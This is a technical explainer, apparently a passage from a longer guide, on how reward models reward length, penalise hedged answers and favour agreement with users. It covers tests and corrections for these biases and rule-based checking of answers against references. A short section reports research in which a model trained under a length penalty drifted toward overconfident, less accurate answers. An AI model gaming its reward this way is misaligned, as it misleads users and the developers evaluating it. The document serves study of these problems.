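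The researchers collected about 100 long ChatGPT answers that contained unnecessary calculations and reached a wrong result. One researcher checked by hand that each was wrong. They paired each answer with "The answer is X", where X was the correct number. They then asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT which answer was better, showing every pair in both orders in case position affected the choice.

Given a short correct answer and a long wrong one, GPT-4 chose the correct answer in 61% of cases and the wrong one in 34%, while ChatGPT consistently preferred the wrong one. When both answers were correct, both models favoured the long one, and their explanations often criticised the short one for lacking detail.

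Chiang and Lee wanted to test the reward models behind ChatGPT and Llama but had no access to them, so they used prompted judges from 2023 as stand-ins. A judge compares two answers side by side under written instructions, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. The judge's instructions, which were to ignore length but consider depth and level of detail, may also have influenced the result. The experiment's answer pairs fit the Berlin problem, but its percentages do not apply to a trained reward model or to current judges.

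### Newer reward models can penalize length

Fein and colleagues tested five trained reward models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One was the second large OpenAssistant model, based on DeBERTa. The other four were newer. Skywork developed three of them, and Malik and colleagues trained the fourth, which has 8 billion parameters, at the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution from 100 that a Llama model had generated. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the result. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution separately with the concise and padded versions of the correct one. If padding made no difference, the reward model would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

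The first two columns of figures show how often it did so. The last column gives the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, the more varied test set by Malik and colleagues. This measures how strongly longer answers tend to have higher scores, without assuming a straight-line relationship.

| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when concise | Chose the correct solution when padded | Score and length on RewardBench 2 |
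|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

When the correct and incorrect solutions had similar lengths, the OpenAssistant model did no better than guessing. It reached 83.7% when the only change was padding the correct solutions, so it was mostly rewarding length. It would probably have scored padded incorrect solutions higher just as often, although the experiment did not include any.

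The four newer models have the opposite problem. They recognised most concise correct solutions, but all did worse when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI's model lost 25 percentage points and ended up not far above chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which created a preference for short ones. A less capable model wrote the padding, so clumsy or confusing prose may also explain part of the drop.

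Newer reward models do not always prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all four still tended to rise with length. That correlation is across different questions, some of which need longer answers, and it includes cases where the longer answer is better. The GSM8K comparison holds the question and correctness constant, so it is better evidence about length alone, but only for school mathematics.

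Fein and colleagues also had each reward model score 64 answers to the same request. The average absolute correlation between score and length across the five models was 0.10 for general requests and 0.076 for mathematics problems. Both are far smaller than the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The two studies used different questions and answers, so the comparison is imprecise, but current reward models seem to depend much less on length than the early WebGPT ones.

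The "concise" solutions in this experiment averaged 171 words, about the same as the incorrect ones (184), while the padded ones averaged 477. The concise solutions still explained every step of the calculation, so these results don't show how the same models would score a single year against a sentence. A model that gives low scores to 477-word arithmetic solutions might still score a 14-word sentence about Berlin above a one-word answer.

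### Answers of a word or a phrase

A small test from April 2026 comes closer to the Berlin question. In an appendix, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives a reward model's scores for five answers to "What is the capital of Italy?":

- Rome
- It is Rome
- Rome, also known as The Eternal City
- Rome, GA
- Rome, also known as The City of Love

Plain "Rome" scored highest. The opening words "It is" lowered the score, which rose sharply once "Rome" appeared but stayed below that of the plain answer. The true nickname also lowered the score at first, and the score later recovered only partly. "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, and the false nickname also scored below "Rome".

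Here the reward model clearly favours a one-word correct answer over longer ones. But this is only one question and one model, which had 32 billion parameters and was specially trained to make its score meaningful after every word. None of the five answers is like C, because none argues for Milan in a full sentence. "The City of Love" is a false detail, but that answer still names the right capital, and "Rome, GA" isn't a fluent explanation.

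RewardBench 2 covers more questions. Its "Ties" section has 102 prompts with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers. In results Malik and colleagues published in 2025, Skywork-Llama-8B scored 81.2 out of 100 and AllenAI's 8B model scored 76.4. Good reward models can therefore recognise many very short correct answers. But the section does not pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one, so a model could do well on it and still choose C over A.

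The results also vary widely between models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports Ties scores for reward models that the researcher trained on the same preference data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.0, while the one based on Qwen3 8B scored only 20.9 and the one based on Qwen3 14B scored 81.5. Someone choosing a reward model for short factual answers cannot assume that two models of the same size will behave alike.

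The wording of a short answer can matter more than its length. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues added doubt to correct answers, in the form "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1989," and compared them with direct wrong answers. The doubt made the correct answers longer, yet the five reward models chose them less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the doubtful correct answer over the direct wrong one only 46.3% of the time. This effect is separate from length bias, and a simple comparison of long and short answers would miss it.

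Reward models can score single words without technical difficulty. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That question has no correct answer, so the scores show which replies the models score highly but not whether they can identify correct answers.

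None of these tests compares a bare correct phrase with a long, fluent wrong answer across many factual questions and several current reward models. Chiang and Lee had nearly the right pairs but used judges instead of reward models, and the concise chat answers of Liu and colleagues were still around 40 tokens long. The 126 factual questions from Borisov and colleagues already have bare correct answers and would need only long wrong ones added, but so far they have been used to measure how much chatbots write. Users of a particular reward model still have to test whether it scores a correct "1989" above a well-written sentence that wrongly gives 1991.

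## Testing a reward model and correcting its scores for length

A reward model is worth testing on the kind of question it will score before it is used to rank answers. A small test that needs four answers per question and no training shows whether length distorts the scores and in which direction. The direction matters because a penalty on long answers helps a model that favours them but worsens one that favours short answers.

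### The four-answer test

For each question, write a short correct answer, a long correct answer, a short wrong answer and a long wrong answer. The Berlin candidates already include one of each: A, B, E and C. Score all four, then compare each correct answer with each wrong one:

| Comparison | Berlin scores | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct against short wrong | A 0.5, E 0.6 | Wrong answer |
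| Long correct against long wrong | B 2.0, C 1.2 | Correct answer |
| Short correct against long wrong | A 0.5, C 1.2 | Wrong answer |
| Long correct against short wrong | B 2.0, E 0.6 | Correct answer |

Over a few hundred questions, count how often the correct answer wins each comparison. The first two rates involve answers of similar length, so they show whether the model can recognise a correct answer at all. The last two show how length affects that ability. These invented rates illustrate the main patterns:

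| Reward model | Short correct, short wrong | Long correct, long wrong | Short correct, long wrong | Long correct, short wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises correct answers, ignores length | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Favours long answers | 70% | 70% | 45% | 90% |
| Favours short answers | 70% | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| Responds only to length | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

With 200 questions, chance can easily move a rate near 50% by 7 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between the rates mean little.

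The score gaps show how much length matters compared with correctness. B leads E by 1.4, while A trails C by 0.7. Correctness raises the correct answer's relative score in both comparisons, but length raises it in the first and lowers it in the second. If the two effects simply add up, correctness contributes half the sum of the gaps (0.35) and length contributes half the difference (1.05), so length affects the score three times as much as correctness on this question. A single question is weak evidence, but the same calculation works on average gaps over the whole test.

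Differences in wording can distort the test. C differs from B in its closing remark as well as its year, and the remark might affect its score. A better long wrong answer would be B with 1989 changed to 1991. The same person or language model should also write all four answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. If one chatbot writes the correct answers and another writes the wrong ones, the scores will partly reflect which chatbot wrote each answer.

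Deliberate errors can make the test too easy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models were worse at detecting mistakes language models made on their own than mistakes they were instructed to make. The best test material is therefore real wrong answers from the user's own language models.

### Adding a hedged answer

A fifth answer tests how the model scores doubt: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1989." Unlike D, it settles on one year, so it is correct. A reward model that gives both answers a low score is penalizing doubt without accounting for whether the answer settles on one year.

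Fein and colleagues propose an order for such answers. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a doubtful correct one, followed by a doubtful wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. The direct wrong answer ranks last because it gives the reader no warning and so does more harm. The five reward models they tested often broke this order. The table shows each model's loss on doubtful correct answers across four datasets, which averaged 22.6 percentage points. It also gives two results for PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

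| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | Doubtful correct answer beats direct wrong one | Doubtful wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 points | 40.1% | 31.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 62.8% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 66.8% | 8.3% |

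The OpenAssistant model's accuracy falls least, but mainly because it was low to begin with. Given two wrong answers, only one of which expressed doubt, Skywork-Llama-8B chose that one just 8.3% of the time. Best-of-n selection with such a model would tend to discard answers that express doubt, including correct ones.

Expressing doubt also makes an answer longer. If a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to doubtful ones, the two effects can cancel out, and a comparison with the bare answer "1989" would show no problem. A fairer comparison is with a direct sentence of the same length as the doubtful one, such as "The answer to the question you have asked me is 1989."

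### RewardBench 2

Public tests cover more questions than most users could write themselves and let users compare models. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, Factuality and Ties are the most relevant to questions with known answers.

Factuality has 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. The reward model scores four answers to each question, one accurate and three with errors, and gets a point only if it scores the accurate one highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The answers came from a range of language models, some of which were told to insert subtle mistakes.

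The labels came from language models too. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues assembled sets of four. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set and dropped the roughly 30% of sets where the two models disagreed. People checked only a sample of the rest. A "correct" label therefore means that two language models agreed, and any error they shared could remain in the test.

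Each Ties question has several valid answers. Malik and colleagues wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked them by hand. A reward model must score every valid answer above every invalid one. The Berlin scores would fail this requirement because A scores below both C and E. The score gap between valid and invalid answers must also exceed the gap between the highest and lowest valid ones, which penalizes a model that scores "red" much higher than "green" as a colour of the rainbow.

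These are some of the results from 2025, when the test came out. The average covers all six parts.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen-72B | Judge | 87.2 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama-70B | Judge | 84.6 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Reward model | 79.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
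| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-70B | Reward model | 81.3 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Reward model | 74.3 | 76.4 | 72.8 |

Skywork-Llama-8B still led the public ranking when Fein and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, but only about five points separated the top five models. The best judge beat it on Factuality and Ties. Its lead in the 2025 average came from other parts of the test, such as following precise instructions.

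Reward models with similar average scores can differ widely in factual ability. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two different collections of preference pairs. One averaged 69.4 and scored 75.4 on Factuality. The other had a slightly higher average, 70.5, but scored only 62.5 on Factuality.

RewardBench 2 also predicts fairly well how a model will perform in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average on those tests was 0.87. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, a collection of short factual questions and the closest of the seven to the Berlin question. PopQA results also correlated less with results on the other tests, so RewardBench 2 may not be the cause. Even so, a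 good RewardBench 2 score doesn't replace the four-answer test.

### RM-Bench

RM-Bench comes closer to the four-answer test because it varies correctness and style separately. Comparing the three styles of each correct answer with the three styles of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues divide into three levels:

- **Easy:** the correct answer is the more detailed or more formatted one.
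- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer is the more detailed or more formatted one.

Liu and colleagues labeled answers differently for each subject. For code, they ran tests on the programs, and for mathematics, they compared results with known answers. For the chat questions, human annotators checked both GPT-4o's correct answers and the planted errors, and fewer than 200 of 519 questions passed. GPT-4o also wrote the plainer versions by rewriting the detailed ones, which may occasionally have removed the error from a concise "wrong" answer.

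The best average across all subjects in 2024 was 70.1%, from Skywork-Reward, an earlier version of Skywork-Llama-8B. Besides its 46.6% on hard comparisons, it scored 89.0% on easy ones and 74.7% on normal ones. The chat questions alone show a stronger effect:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024 version) | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
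| SOLAR-10.7B | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

The Skywork model scored the correct answer above the one with a factual error in four out of five cases when their style was equal. But when the wrong answer had the fuller style, the model scored it higher about two times in three, so style outweighed errors that the model could often detect.

SOLAR is a chatbot rather than a dedicated reward model, and Liu and colleagues calculated its scores from the probabilities it assigns to the words of each answer. It did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests a mild preference for the plainer style. Its average across all subjects was only 64.8%, partly because it did little better than guessing on code and mathematics.

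### Changing the training pairs

Someone who trains their own reward model can try to remove length bias by changing the training data. Singhal and colleagues tried three such changes. The table shows how often each resulting model agreed with the human choice and how closely its scores followed answer length.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation with length | Stack Exchange accuracy | Stack Exchange correlation with length |
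|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 |
| Pairs balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Only pairs the model found difficult | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 |

**Balancing** means discarding pairs until length no longer predicts the choice. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were equal. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but left a model barely better than guessing and less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which is correct 55.7% of the time. Part of the drop in accuracy may be harmless, since a model that ignores length loses whatever accuracy it got from length alone. The smaller training set probably hurt too. On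 the chatbot conversations, balancing cut accuracy from 80% to 73.1% and hardly changed the correlation.

**Mismatched pairs** worked better. Singhal and colleagues took an answer that a rater had rejected and labelled it as preferred to a good answer to a different question. For example, "1991." would be labelled as a better answer to the Berlin question than "Au", the chemical symbol for gold. Such pairs train the model to score on-topic answers higher, which it cannot do from length alone. Accuracy rose slightly on both question-answering datasets, and the correlation with length fell but did not disappear. However, these pairs do not train the model to prefer correct answers, and in the example, training raises the score of a wrong year.

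Some developers instead train a reward model to return several scores, including one for correctness and one for verbosity, so that a user can ignore the verbosity score. Liu and colleagues examined these two scores from Nemotron-340B-Reward. The correctness score clearly separated good answers from bad ones only for safety questions, where good answers refused a harmful request and bad ones helped with it. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

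### Subtracting a length term

The simplest correction for a finished reward model is to charge for every word:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · n(y)

Here r′ is the corrected score, n(y) is the number of words in the answer, and λ is the penalty per word. The correction takes very little computation and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Choosing λ is the difficult part. One way is to pad correct answers without adding information and measure how much the score rises per extra word. If padding lowers the score, λ should be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

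A penalty per word that suits one reward model may not suit another, because their scores have different scales. Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between right and wrong answers on RewardBench 2 was 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. If the right answer were 30 words longer than the wrong one, a penalty of 0.10 points per word would cancel the first gap but less than a third of the second.

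Even with a well-chosen λ, the penalty lowers the score as much for a useful word as for padding. It can also cause problems when developers train a language model on the corrected score. Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty on three datasets, and on WebGPT and Stack Exchange the training failed to raise the reward. Training succeeded on the chatbot conversations and cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred the new answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

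A straight-line penalty for length assumes that each extra word raises the score by the same amount. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang and colleagues avoid this assumption by fitting a smooth curve to the data to estimate the typical score for answers of each length. They then subtract that estimate from each answer's score.

Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models, using general requests with 64 answers each. Across all the answers pooled together, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a ranking only compares answers to the same request, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116, so the method had removed a pattern that existed mainly between requests.

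The same thing happened with school mathematics problems, where it also made the selected answers less accurate. In best-of-64 selection, the share of correct answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A length correction for ranking therefore has to be estimated and checked by comparing answers to the same question.

### Removing length from the hidden state

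Fein and colleagues correct the score inside the reward model. They take the length direction, the difference between the average hidden states of padded and concise answers, and delete that part of the hidden state before the scoring layer uses it. If h is the hidden state of an answer and p is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected hidden state is:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the hidden state points in the length direction. The strength α is 1 for a full removal. Because the scoring layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

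w · h′ = w · h − α(p · h)(w · p)

The correction is the amount of length in the hidden state multiplied by the weight that the scoring layer gives it. Long answers lose points if the model rewards length (w · p is positive) and gain points if it penalizes length (w · p is negative). Nobody has to choose how many points to add or subtract per word.

The table shows how often the corrected models chose the correct solution in the GSM8K comparison of concise and padded solutions. The last two columns give the padded rate minus the concise rate, in percentage points, so zero means no length bias.

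| Reward model | Concise, after correction | Padded, after correction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The gap shrank for every model, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. The four newer models kept their accuracy on concise solutions. The OpenAssistant model ended up slightly below 50% on both kinds, because its scores had depended on little besides length.

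The correction slightly reduced accuracy on other tasks. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with most of the loss in the OpenAssistant and AllenAI models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the direction learned from mathematics also strengthened the tendency to score longer RewardBench 2 answers higher, raising the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. A direction learned from one kind of question can therefore increase length bias on another.

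In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the correction almost eliminated the correlation between score and length among answers to the same problem. The share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, because their length bias in this setting was already small.

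The same method also reduces the bias against answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure" and removed it. The loss of accuracy on correct answers that expressed doubt fell from as much as 30.6 points to less than 2 points in every model, and in two models these answers did slightly better than direct ones. The method failed for another bias, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

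The method's main practical limit is that it needs the model's hidden states, so it works for downloadable models but not for a service that returns only a score.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can reduce length bias and still make the answers worse. One way this happens is that penalizing one surface feature makes another feature a better way to raise the score, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

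They trained a small Llama model to write answers that Skywork-Llama-8B would score highly, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times. TriviaQA, in the table, is a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
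| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. The penalty probably had this effect because expressions of doubt add words and reward models already score them lower, so leaving them out both avoids the length penalty and raises the score. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only with questions of that kind would have missed both changes.

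This result comes from one language model and one reward model, and the harm came from training. Ranking existing answers does not change how a language model writes, but best-of-n selection with a length penalty could still pick short, overconfident answers more often if the candidates include them.

Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and flattery in 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the chatbot and the post. A reward for brevity could therefore also reward telling people what they want to hear.

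Ordinary tests of reward models cannot rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a mathematical example of four cases that differ only in the language model that generates new answers. The correction gets identical results on a fixed set of test answers in all four cases, so the test cannot distinguish them even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In the first case, the correction succeeds without side effects. In the second, it improves the answers but strengthens another bias. In the third, it shifts the bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it makes the answers worse without shifting the bias. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded without side effects.

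They advise examining the answers that win under the corrected score. For ranking, that means running best-of-n selection with and without the correction, on candidates from at least two unrelated language models, and comparing the winners' correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Questions with reference answers make it easier to check whether the winners are more often right with the correction.

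### Correcting the Berlin scores

Suppose that the padding test, over many questions, shows that each extra word adds about 0.10 points. Subtracting 0.10 per word changes the Berlin scores as follows:

| | Correct? | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 13 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| E | No | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | No | 14 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| D | No | 3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

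C, the long wrong answer, drops from second place to fourth and now scores below A. B stays first. The corrected scores rank the correct answer above the incorrect one in five of the six possible pairs, up from four.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. Before the correction, C leads A by 0.7 and has 13 more words, so A overtakes it only if the penalty is more than 0.7 / 13, or about 0.054 per word. B leads E by 1.4 and has 12 more words, so a penalty above about 0.117 per word puts E first. At 0.12 per word, best-of-n selection would return "1991." even though the uncorrected scores picked a correct answer.

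A length penalty cannot put A above E, because both are one word long and lose the same amount, which leaves E 0.1 ahead. Correcting for length adds no information about when the Wall fell, so the scoring has to use the reference answer to tell "1989" from "1991" reliably.

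## Checking answers against the ground truth with text rules

The simplest way to tell "1989" from "1991" is to compare the text of each candidate with the reference answer. A text rule does this with ordinary code, which takes almost no compute and gives the same verdict every time. But it doesn't account for meaning, so the verdict depends on how the candidate is worded.

### Normalising and comparing the text

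To a computer, "1989." and "1989" are different strings. Most rules therefore start by normalising both texts, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter. The usual recipe comes from SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension dataset:

1. Change capital letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

Candidate B becomes "berlin wall fell in 1989 after weeks of protests in east germany", which has 12 words.

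Exact match, the strictest rule, accepts a candidate only if its normalised text is identical to the reference. The containment test accepts it if the reference appears anywhere inside it. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

Precision = shared words / words in the candidate

Recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

B shares one word with the reference, "1989". Its precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1/1, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. The rules give these results for the five candidates:

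| | Correct? | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Yes | 12 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | Rejects | Accepts |
| C | No | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| D | No | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | Rejects | Accepts |
| E | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |

None of the rules classifies all five answers correctly. Exact match rejects B, and containment accepts D, the hedged answer. Token F1 gives D a higher score than B, so any cutoff low enough to accept B also accepts D.

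B had the highest score from the invented reward model, but its length lowers its exact match and F1 scores. When the reference is a single word, a candidate of n words that includes it once has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). Every extra word lowers F1, whether it adds a useful fact, a false claim or nothing.

Longer references cause a different problem, because F1 gives every word the same weight. If the reference were "9 November 1989", the wrong answer "9 November 1991" would score 0.67 and "1989" alone only 0.50. F1 also ignores word order, so "September 8, 2010" rightly gets a perfect score against "8 September 2010", but "Germany beat Brazil" also gets one against "Brazil beat Germany".

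Containment tests are least reliable when the reference is a common word. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference "No". A typical rule rejects the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic", though it means the same thing. A containment test for the whole word "no" also rejects that answer, but accepts "Yes, there is no doubt about it."

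### Variants, numbers and marked answers

When a dataset lists several accepted answers to a question, exact match accepts a candidate that matches any of them, and F1 uses the highest score against any of them. These lists are rarely complete, though. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, the accepted answers to a question about Beijing's former names omitted "Jicheng", which is correct.

A regular expression, a pattern that describes many strings at once, can cover variants more compactly. One pattern could accept "9 November 1989", "November 9, 1989" and "9 Nov 1989", but it would still cover only the variants its writer thought of.

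Numbers need separate treatment. Deleting punctuation helps by turning "1,000" into "1000", but it also turns "3.5" into "35", so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten can pass exact match. A checker should parse numbers before deleting punctuation. It also needs rules for units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that rule-based checkers can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

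Many checkers allow a small relative error, accepting a candidate if:

|candidate − reference| ≤ t × |reference|

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.0001 on whole-number answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, because 0.0001 of the reference is then at least 1. Accepting an answer that is off by one is harmless for a city's population, but not when the question asks for an exact count.

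The rules work better on a short final answer than on a whole explanation. If the language model is prompted to finish with a line such as "Answer: 1989", the code can compare only what follows the label. B would then pass exact match and keep its sentence about the protests. D would still fail, because its final answer would be "1989 or 1990".

Extraction can go wrong too. Some checkers take the last number in the text when they find no label, so they would extract 28 instead of 1989 from "The Wall fell in 1989, 28 years after it went up." *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

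### Exact match on generated answers

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much these rules differ from human marking. They took 301 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two annotators, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it. A third annotator settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

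The table shows four of the systems. InstructGPT was an OpenAI language model that answered from memory. DPR copied its answers from Wikipedia passages, while EMDR² wrote short answers based on them.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, shown 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% |
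| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |

EMDR² ranked first of the 12 systems by exact match, and both versions of InstructGPT ranked last. InstructGPT with examples ranked first by human marking. Across all the systems, the rank correlation with human marking was only 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The two InstructGPT rows show how much the format of the answers affected the exact-match score. The 64 sample questions and answers raised human-marked accuracy by 4.4 points but exact match by 21.3 points, probably because they showed the model how short its answers should be.

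A containment test would have accepted some of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected. In about 10% of them, the reference appeared inside an explanatory sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Many others used a synonym or a different form of a name, which containment can't detect.

Regular expressions did better in a second experiment. Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of the systems on 444 questions from the TREC competition, whose reference answers are regular expressions. Scoring with these expressions ranked the systems in the same order as human annotators did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points.

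### Containment on generated answers

EVOUNA, the collection of marked answers from five systems, provides a larger test of containment. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, after removing questions with changing answers or badly flawed references. They applied exact match to DPR+FiD, a search-based system that gives very short answers, and containment to the other four systems, which were chatbots and language models.

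| System | Natural Questions: rule | Natural Questions: human | TriviaQA: rule | TriviaQA: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

The rules underestimated every system, by 7 to 17 points. On Natural Questions they also reversed one pair: DPR+FiD scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5 by rule but lower by human marking. On TriviaQA the order stayed the same. (Another table in the paper gives different human scores, but the ones above fit its figures for how often the rules were right.)

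Nearly all the errors were false rejections. Across all the Natural Questions answers, the rules rejected about 20% of the correct ones and accepted about 4% of the wrong ones. "Correct" here means a person judged that the answer agreed with the references, so these rates don't include errors in the references.

Wang and colleagues sorted 500 of the errors on Natural Questions by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
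|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 41% | "the photosynthetic process" for "photosynthesis" |
| Only part of the reference appears | 24% | "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci" |
| Synonym | 20% | "a medical practitioner" for "physician" |
| Different structure | 11% | "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010" |
| Misleading mention | 5% | Naming the right author while crediting another |

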